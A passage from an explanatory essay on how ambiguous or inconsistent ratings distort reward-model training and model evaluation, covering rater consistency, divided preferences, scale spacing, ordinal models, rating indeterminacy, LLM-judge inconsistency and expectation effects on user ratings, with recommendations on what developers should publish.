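The assumption can fail even when everyone rates honestly. If 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and all of them call their preference slight, the average z is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.55. If they all use the stronger grade, the average is 0.60. The reward model would learn a smaller lead for A from the slight ratings than from the stronger ones, although 60% of people prefer A in both cases.

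Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives the grade a common meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Someone who strongly prefers the less popular answer would have to mark it as worse.

If the assumption holds, finer grades provably let a reward model learn more from the same number of comparisons, because they make it harder for the model to fit random noise. In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate, and including some ties helped.

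### Learning only the order of the ratings

A developer can also ignore the distances between ratings. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do this for simulated robots. People watch short clips of a robot and give each one a rating. At each step of training, their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predicted scores, and calculates

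loss = average of (predicted rank − rating)².

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The loss is zero when the ranks match the ratings, however far apart the scores are. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, instead requires the developer to set boundaries between classes and pulls all the clips in a class towards the same score.

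If ratings contain no errors, R4 provably accepts every reward function that ranks every clip in a higher rating class above every clip in a lower one, and rejects all others. This suits a scale whose steps have unknown sizes, but R4 learns nothing directly about which of two clips with the same rating is better.

Eight people tested the method, seven with a robot arm reaching for a target and six with a one-legged robot learning to hop. Each person chose how many classes to use and could add a lower one if they saw a clip worse than anything before. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12 classes, with reported averages of 6.22 for the arm and 6.57 for the hopper. Whole numbers from seven and six people can't produce those averages, so the figures may include other participants or contain an error.

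| Task | Final score with R4 | Final score with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Arm (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper (higher is better) | 1,410 | 724 |

R4 did better on both tasks despite the different scales. But Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so one person's 3 never had to mean the same as another's. Although the study did not test this, a developer who wanted a single reward model could draw each set of clips from one person's ratings, which would cancel differences in leniency as comparisons do.

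When ratings are noisy, R4 fits each clip's average rating. The researchers conclude that it still ranks the clips correctly as long as better clips get higher average ratings. Pooling the two groups' ratings of X and Y breaks that condition, because the answer both groups like less gets the higher average.

### Raters who choose less consistently

Some raters pick the better answer almost every time, while others are careless or unsure. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, represent this with a number, c, that multiplies the difference between two answers:

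P(the rater prefers A to B) = σ( c × (r(A) − r(B)) ).

c doesn't cancel, because it multiplies the difference instead of adding to each answer. When A leads by 1, a rater with a c of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a c of 0.5 picks A 62% of the time. If every pair goes to the same mixture of raters, a pooled reward model gets the sizes of the leads wrong but keeps their order. If different raters judge different pairs, it can get the order wrong too.

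| Comparison | True lead over C | Raters' consistency, c | Wins against C | Lead that a pooled model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| B against C | 3 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.5 |

B is much the better answer, but the pooled model ranks A first because more consistent raters compared A with C.

Liu, Lu and Sun estimate c and the reward together, using information about the rater, such as age or gender, to estimate c. The data can't determine both without a further assumption, because doubling everyone's c and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fix part of the formula for c in advance.

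They also assume that everyone shares the same underlying reward. If most raters like detailed answers and one person reliably picks the brief ones, the model can fit those choices only with a negative c. Liu, Lu and Sun describe such a rater as showing "non-expert or even adversarial behavior", but the rater may just have different preferences.

### Raters who want different things

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies what pooled comparisons produce when people want different things. In one example, three equally common types of people prefer summaries of different lengths.

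| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, yet DPO ranks it first. Types 1 and 3 each choose medium over short 73% of the time, and type 2 does so 5% of the time, so medium wins 50.3% of these comparisons. It wins just as often against long. Type 2's strong dislike of giving up the short summary has little effect because each comparison records only which summary won, not how strongly the rater preferred it.

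With unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to another one drawn from the dataset. The researchers say similar reasoning applies to reward models trained on comparisons. An answer's rank therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included.

Another example has two equally common types of people. One values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, at 5. DPO favors the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but favors the first when the third makes up 4%. People's values are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same mix would not help.

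To see how often this might matter, the researchers estimated Americans' preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions about public issues. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). These figures show that the problem occurs with real opinions, but not how common it is in preference data, because survey options are not AI answers.

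### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can use anonymous comparisons alone to reliably rank answers by their average value to people. The table gives a simple case with two groups.

| | United group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of A over B | −0.2 for everyone | +6 for one third, −1.54 for the rest |
| Average lead of A | −0.2 | +0.97 |
| Comparisons that A wins | 45% | 45% |
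| Same person picks A twice | 20% | 35% |

A developer who gets one anonymous label from each person sees A win 45% of the time in both the united group and the divided group, even though B is better on average in the united group and A is better in the divided one. This limits what Zhang and colleagues' reward models, which predict the spread of opinion, can achieve with anonymous labels.

The last row shows how knowing that two labels came from the same person can help. In the divided group, someone who picks A once will probably pick it again. The developer needs only a code that links the labels, not the rater's name or background. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much people differ about each pair, then add a correction to DPO. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the trained model towards the answers with the highest average value.

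With more information, a developer can do without the approximation. If one person of every type judges every pair, it can train only on the pairs where all of them agree. For two types whose leads for A are g and h, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are

exp(g) × exp(h) = exp(g + h),

so the unanimous choices reveal the sum of the leads, and therefore their average. This is different from dropping disputed pairs as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, because NVIDIA did not select its annotators to represent each type.

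The researchers tried this with simulated people who preferred long, short or medium-length exchanges, using pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset.

| Training | Reward model agrees with the average preference | DPO agrees with the average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels, pooled | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Pooling did only moderate damage here. The better method would also be expensive with real people, because the researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and is guaranteed to find the right result must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use those pairs can instead train a reward model for each type, average their scores, and relabel the data with the averages.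 This takes more computing and requires enough labels from each type.

Even when a developer knows who gave each label, the labels don't show whether one rater has a stronger preference than another or is just more consistent. Suppose Ann picks A over B 88% of the time and Ben picks it 62% of the time. Shirali and colleagues' model treats Ann's preference as stronger and gives it more weight in the average. Liu, Lu and Sun's model treats her as more consistent and assumes that she and Ben value the answers equally. Both models predict the same choices, so the developer needs other evidence to choose between them, such as how often Ben misses plain errors in answers that experts have already checked.

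## How ambiguous ratings affect evaluation results

Developers also use ratings to decide which of two systems is better, and ambiguous ratings can change the winner. This can happen even if every rater uses a five-point scale the same way, because which system has the higher mean score can depend on the value assigned to each step of the scale.

### How label spacing can change the winner

Three raters give system P scores of 3, 3 and 3, and give system Q scores of 1, 4 and 5. If every step on the scale is equal, Q has the higher average, 3.33 to 3. But the raters may consider a 1 terrible and see little difference between a 3 and a 5. If we instead value the five labels at 1, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, P has the higher average, 3 to 2.83.

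Both sets of values keep the labels in the same order, and the ratings can't tell us which set is right. We can see when the choice matters by writing the mean as

mean = v(1) + g(2)S(2) + g(3)S(3) + g(4)S(4) + g(5)S(5).

Here v(1) is the value of the lowest label, g(k) is the size of the step up to label k, and S(k) is the share of ratings at label k or higher.

| System | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
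|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Q | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

P is ahead in the first two columns and Q in the last two, so either can score higher depending on how the steps are spaced. If the two lower steps are worth 1 point each, P scores higher whenever the two upper steps are worth less than two-thirds of a point each. If one system were ahead or tied in every column, the other could not score higher under any spacing.

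Some reversals are possible but far-fetched. In the next example, S is ahead only in the first column.

| System | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 | Mean with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 97% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 3.97 |
| S | 98% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 3.73 |

S wins only if the step from 1 to 2 is worth more than 25 times as much as each of the other steps. That could be reasonable if a 1 means dangerous medical advice, but probably not if it means a dull poem.

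### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about the same problem in happiness surveys. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that the answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

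Their argument also considers that people who choose the same label may not be equally happy. If one system's answers are rated 4 and 4, and another's are rated 4 and 3, changing the values assigned to the labels can't rank the second system higher. But the second system could still have the higher average merit if its 4 went to a superb answer and the first system's 4s went to answers that barely earned the label.

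Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that most of these reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. In German survey data, they found that changing the label values could not possibly or plausibly reverse the effects of almost all standard demographic variables. In 2022, Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's ratings of their own lives with what they did next, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. The relationship was nearly linear, so a one-point difference predicted a similar change in behaviour anywhere on the scale.

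That result supports the idea that steps on the rating scale are equal only if the chance of leaving changes evenly with how people feel. It also comes from people rating their own lives, and raters may use a scale differently for chatbot answers. A developer could run a similar test by checking whether the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 predict equal changes in how much editing an answer needs to be usable.

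Some mean scores are still useful despite the dispute. A developer can calculate how uneven the steps between rating points would have to be to change which model ranks first, and readers can judge whether that much unevenness is plausible.

### Ordinal models

Statisticians can also analyse ratings without giving the labels fixed values. Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showed in 2018 that treating ordered labels as ordinary numbers can create false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two averages. They recommend ordinal models, which estimate the thresholds between labels.

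The ordered probit model is a common choice. It assumes that the merit of a system's answers, including any noise in the ratings, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of a rating at label k or lower is then

Φ( (t(k) − μ) / σ ),

where t(k) is the threshold above label k and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The developer fixes one system's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1 to set the unit, then estimates the thresholds and the other systems' curves from the ratings. In this simple form all raters share the thresholds, though a developer can combine it with a model of rater severity.

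Bond and Lang's objection also applies to ordinal models. Suppose the model estimates merit, x, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for P, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for Q. P has the higher average. But if we measure merit as exp(x) and convert the thresholds in the same way, the model predicts exactly the same ratings, while Q now has the higher average, 1.65 to P's 1.38, because the new scale gives extra weight to Q's best answers.

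On both scales, P's median answer is better than Q's, and a randomly chosen answer from P beats one from Q 57% of the time. A developer can therefore report either result without deciding how much an excellent answer is worth, but would have to justify a particular scale to claim that P has higher average merit.

### When a rater accepts more than one label

Ordinal models, like means, start from the one label each rater chose, but a rater with a borderline case may have considered two labels reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the instructions leave out context or do not fully define the quality being rated.

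Most rating forms use forced choice, where raters must pick a single label. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. Two labels allow three possible response sets (Yes, No, or both), and five labels allow 31.

People and an LLM judge may resolve an ambiguous question differently, which matters when a developer checks the judge against human ratings. Suppose the developer asks both whether an answer that calls a politician a clown is toxic. People who can see it either way choose Yes to be safe, while the LLM judge chooses No. The developer gets the judge's percentages of Yes and No by asking it the same question many times.

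| | People | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Accept only No | 30% | 30% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% |
| Choose Yes when forced to pick one | 70% | 30% |
| Include Yes in the response set | 70% | 70% |
| Include No in the response set | 70% | 70% |

A developer who used forced choice would see a 40-point gap and opposite majority labels, and might reject the judge even though the response sets match perfectly. People and the judge differ only in which rating they choose when in doubt, and the developer could fix that by adding one sentence to the instructions.

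### Separating interpretation, error and forced choice

Guerdan and colleagues split the process that produces a forced choice into three parts:

forced-choice shares = F × E × response-set shares.

The response-set shares describe how people would interpret the item if they considered it carefully. E is a table of error probabilities, such as the chance that a rater overlooks a label she would accept on reflection. F is a table of the probabilities that a rater picks each label in her response set.

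Suppose a quarter of the people in the example who would accept both labels overlook No. The observed response sets are then 40% only Yes, 30% only No and 30% both. If everyone in doubt still chooses Yes, the forced-choice rate remains 70%, so the developer would see no sign of the error.

We would also get a forced-choice rate of 70% if 70% of people accepted only Yes and 30% accepted only No. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the form has a label for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, the developer can do this by adding "Maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, people would interpret "Maybe" in different ways too.

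The model rests on two assumptions about raters. The first is that the chance of an error does not depend on who the rater is, among people with the same careful response set for an item. The second is that the choice of label does not depend on who the rater is, among people with the same observed response set. The second assumption may well fail when some raters are more lenient than others, since lenient raters are more likely to give a thumbs-up when unsure.

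For one fixed group of raters, the calculation still works if F contains the group's average probabilities. It can fail when a developer estimates F from one group and applies it to another. If experts tend to say No when in doubt and crowdworkers tend to say Yes, a developer who used an F estimated from the experts would misinterpret the crowdworkers' labels.

### How the choice of format affects the choice of judge

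Guerdan and colleagues tested what happens when a developer chooses among several LLM judges by how closely each agrees with people. Their tasks covered qualities such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. They measured how well the chosen judge did at filtering, where it should block the same outputs as people would, and at estimating how common a quality is, such as the share of outputs that are toxic.

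In the final version of their paper, which was published at NeurIPS and covers 11 tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The figure was 34% in the first version, which had a different title, and 30% in an August 2025 version, which covered eight models. All three figures are maximums, so a typical developer would lose less.

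On the toxicity task behind the August version's figure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh when the researchers compared the judges with people's forced choices. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. On some other tasks, the same judge ranked first with both formats.

However, the researchers simulated people's response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The simulation used β, the chance that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the clown example, β is 57% for the judge and 0% for people, because everyone who chose No rejected Yes.

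The researchers measured β for the judges by asking them each question ten times in each format. For fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges, which is good evidence that language models resolve doubt differently. For people, the researchers instead tried a range of values based on the judges' values. The experiments therefore show how much harm forced choice could do if people hide as much doubt as language models do, but they don't measure how much doubt people hide.

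They also kept β the same for every item in a task, but with human raters it probably varies from item to item. Someone who says a polite greeting is not toxic almost certainly rejects the other label, while someone who says the same about the clown remark may not.

Developers who already have forced-choice data need not start again. In the experiments, collecting both formats for just 100 items was enough to estimate the missing response sets and choose judges almost as well as with full information. Where even that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of people's labels with the judge's, using a measure called KL divergence:

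sum over labels of h × log(h / j),

where h is the share of people who choose a label and j is the judge's share. It is 0 when the shares match. This did nearly as well as response sets until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. But in the clown example it is 0.34, so it would still penalise a judge whose response sets match people's perfectly.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

An LLM judge can also give the same answer different scores on different occasions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Each judge scored every answer ten times, with the usual randomness in its word choice.

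The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Random scores on a five-point scale would match their most frequent score more than 20% of the time, because that score comes from the same ten runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also measured this kind of inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

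Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but it does not help when a judge gives nearly everything a high score. On the ten-point scale, two of the larger judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8. The table shows how often two judges scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher than, the same as, or lower than the other answer.

| Judge | Scale | Above | Level | Below |
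|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For Llama, the longer scale turned ties into correct orderings more often than wrong ones. For InternLM, the extra orderings were about as likely to be wrong as right, so the longer scale made the ratings finer but no more informative. GPT-4's preferences are only a proxy for people's, and newer judges may do better than these two.

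A developer can make the scores repeatable by having the judge always pick its most probable score, but this discards the judge's uncertainty. The researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the answer scores 4.4. This method matched or beat ordinary scoring on comparisons for most judges, and it breaks most ties. But averaging again assumes that adjacent scores are equally far apart.

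Scores also depend on what else the judge has to rate. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), gives the example of an argument that a judge scored 5 out of 5 for clarity when rating clarity alone, but 4 when rating it with other criteria. CIP also warns that judges tend to treat higher numbers as better, which can lead them to understate toxicity on a scale where 5 means "very toxic". Developers can test for this by reversing the scale.

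### Answers that divide 25 raters

Even a perfectly consistent judge gives one score where people may have many opinions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected data on such cases in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and obtained 31,250 human judgements of answers to some of them. Each rated answer or pair of answers received 25 independent judgements, compared with the three to five common in preference datasets.

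Jiang and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. All three tracked the human ratings less closely when raters disagreed about an answer, even though the answers were of comparable overall quality. They conclude that current methods tend to rely on the assumption that people share one idea of quality, and so fail to reward answers that appeal to different tastes.

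Part of such a drop would occur even with a perfect judge, because people's average ratings are less precise when they disagree. For example, suppose the true average ratings of a set of answers have a standard deviation of 0.24 points. If raters disagree and their scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.24. A judge that gave every answer its true average would then correlate with the observed averages at only 0.71. If raters mostly agreed and the standard deviation of their scores was 0.6 points, the same judge would reach 0.89.

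A developer can estimate this ceiling by splitting the 25 raters at random into two groups and checking how well one group's averages predict the other's. If a judge reaches the ceiling, the remaining problem is that one average cannot describe a divided group. If it falls well short, it is also missing something that people agree on.

### Rating the expectation

Users of a chatbot usually know its name and have some idea of how good it is supposed to be. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects users' ratings. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models: a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of the GPT and Claude families.

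Before starting, each participant saw a page that described a model from the same family and compared its abilities with the others'. For a third of participants, the page accurately described the model they would use. For another third it described a stronger model (oversold), and for the rest a weaker one (undersold). Participants then worked with their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

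Participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7, before and after the tasks. The table shows the ratings they gave before using the model.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups' ratings differed by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. After the tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, but some of the gap remained, even though two-thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest models and two-thirds of the undersold group were using the strongest.

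The model's description did not affect the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 graded against a rubric. Stronger models led to better work whatever participants had read about them. But the description changed how people worked. On the acronym task, the oversold group's entries were about twice as similar to the model's wording as the undersold group's.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings.

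| Predictor | Coefficient for usefulness | Coefficient for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence with the task | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that user ratings, including those behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as they measure the model. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that descriptions affect ratings. Someone who reports that a model exceeded her expectations has almost said that her opinion of it rose, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. The predictions in the table are also for changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves, and a good model that performs exactly as described should produce no change.

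The study also did not test a leaderboard. Arena hides the models' names until a user has voted, so a flattering description cannot directly bias the vote towards either answer. The finding applies more clearly to thumbs ratings inside a named product. If approval rises after a heavily advertised launch, the developer cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the advertising. High expectations can also lower ratings, since people may judge an answer against what they expected, much as the virtual dog's trainers judged its steps against its earlier behaviour. To separate the effect of the model from that of its reputation, a developer could randomly assign users to the old or new version under the same name.

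### What developers should publish

A claim such as "users rated the new version 4.2 out of 5" leaves nearly all the questions above unanswered. The table lists what readers need to interpret such a claim.

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| The exact question, the wording of each label and the rule for doubtful cases | what raters were supposed to mean |
| The number of ratings at each label, for each system | whether a different spacing would change the winner |
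| Who the raters were, how they received answers and what they knew about the systems | whether one system had more lenient raters or a better reputation |
| Every rating, with an anonymous code for the rater | leniency, agreement and divided opinions |
| Ratings that the same people gave to the same answers twice | how much disagreement is noise |
| How many people did not rate, and which ratings the developer removed | whether the remaining ratings are typical |
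| For an LLM judge, the model version, prompt, settings and scores from repeated runs | whether the result depends on chance or wording |
| People's and the judge's response sets for a sample of items | whether they differ in interpretation or only in how they resolve doubt |

The information in the first two rows takes almost no work to report because the developer already has it, and a reader can redo the calculation for P and Q from the label counts alone. Individual ratings are more sensitive, since someone's pattern of ratings on political or medical answers might identify them. A developer who cannot release individual ratings could still publish each system's results separately for strict and lenient raters. Response sets take raters more time, but a sample of 100 items may be enough to show whether collecting more is worthwhile.
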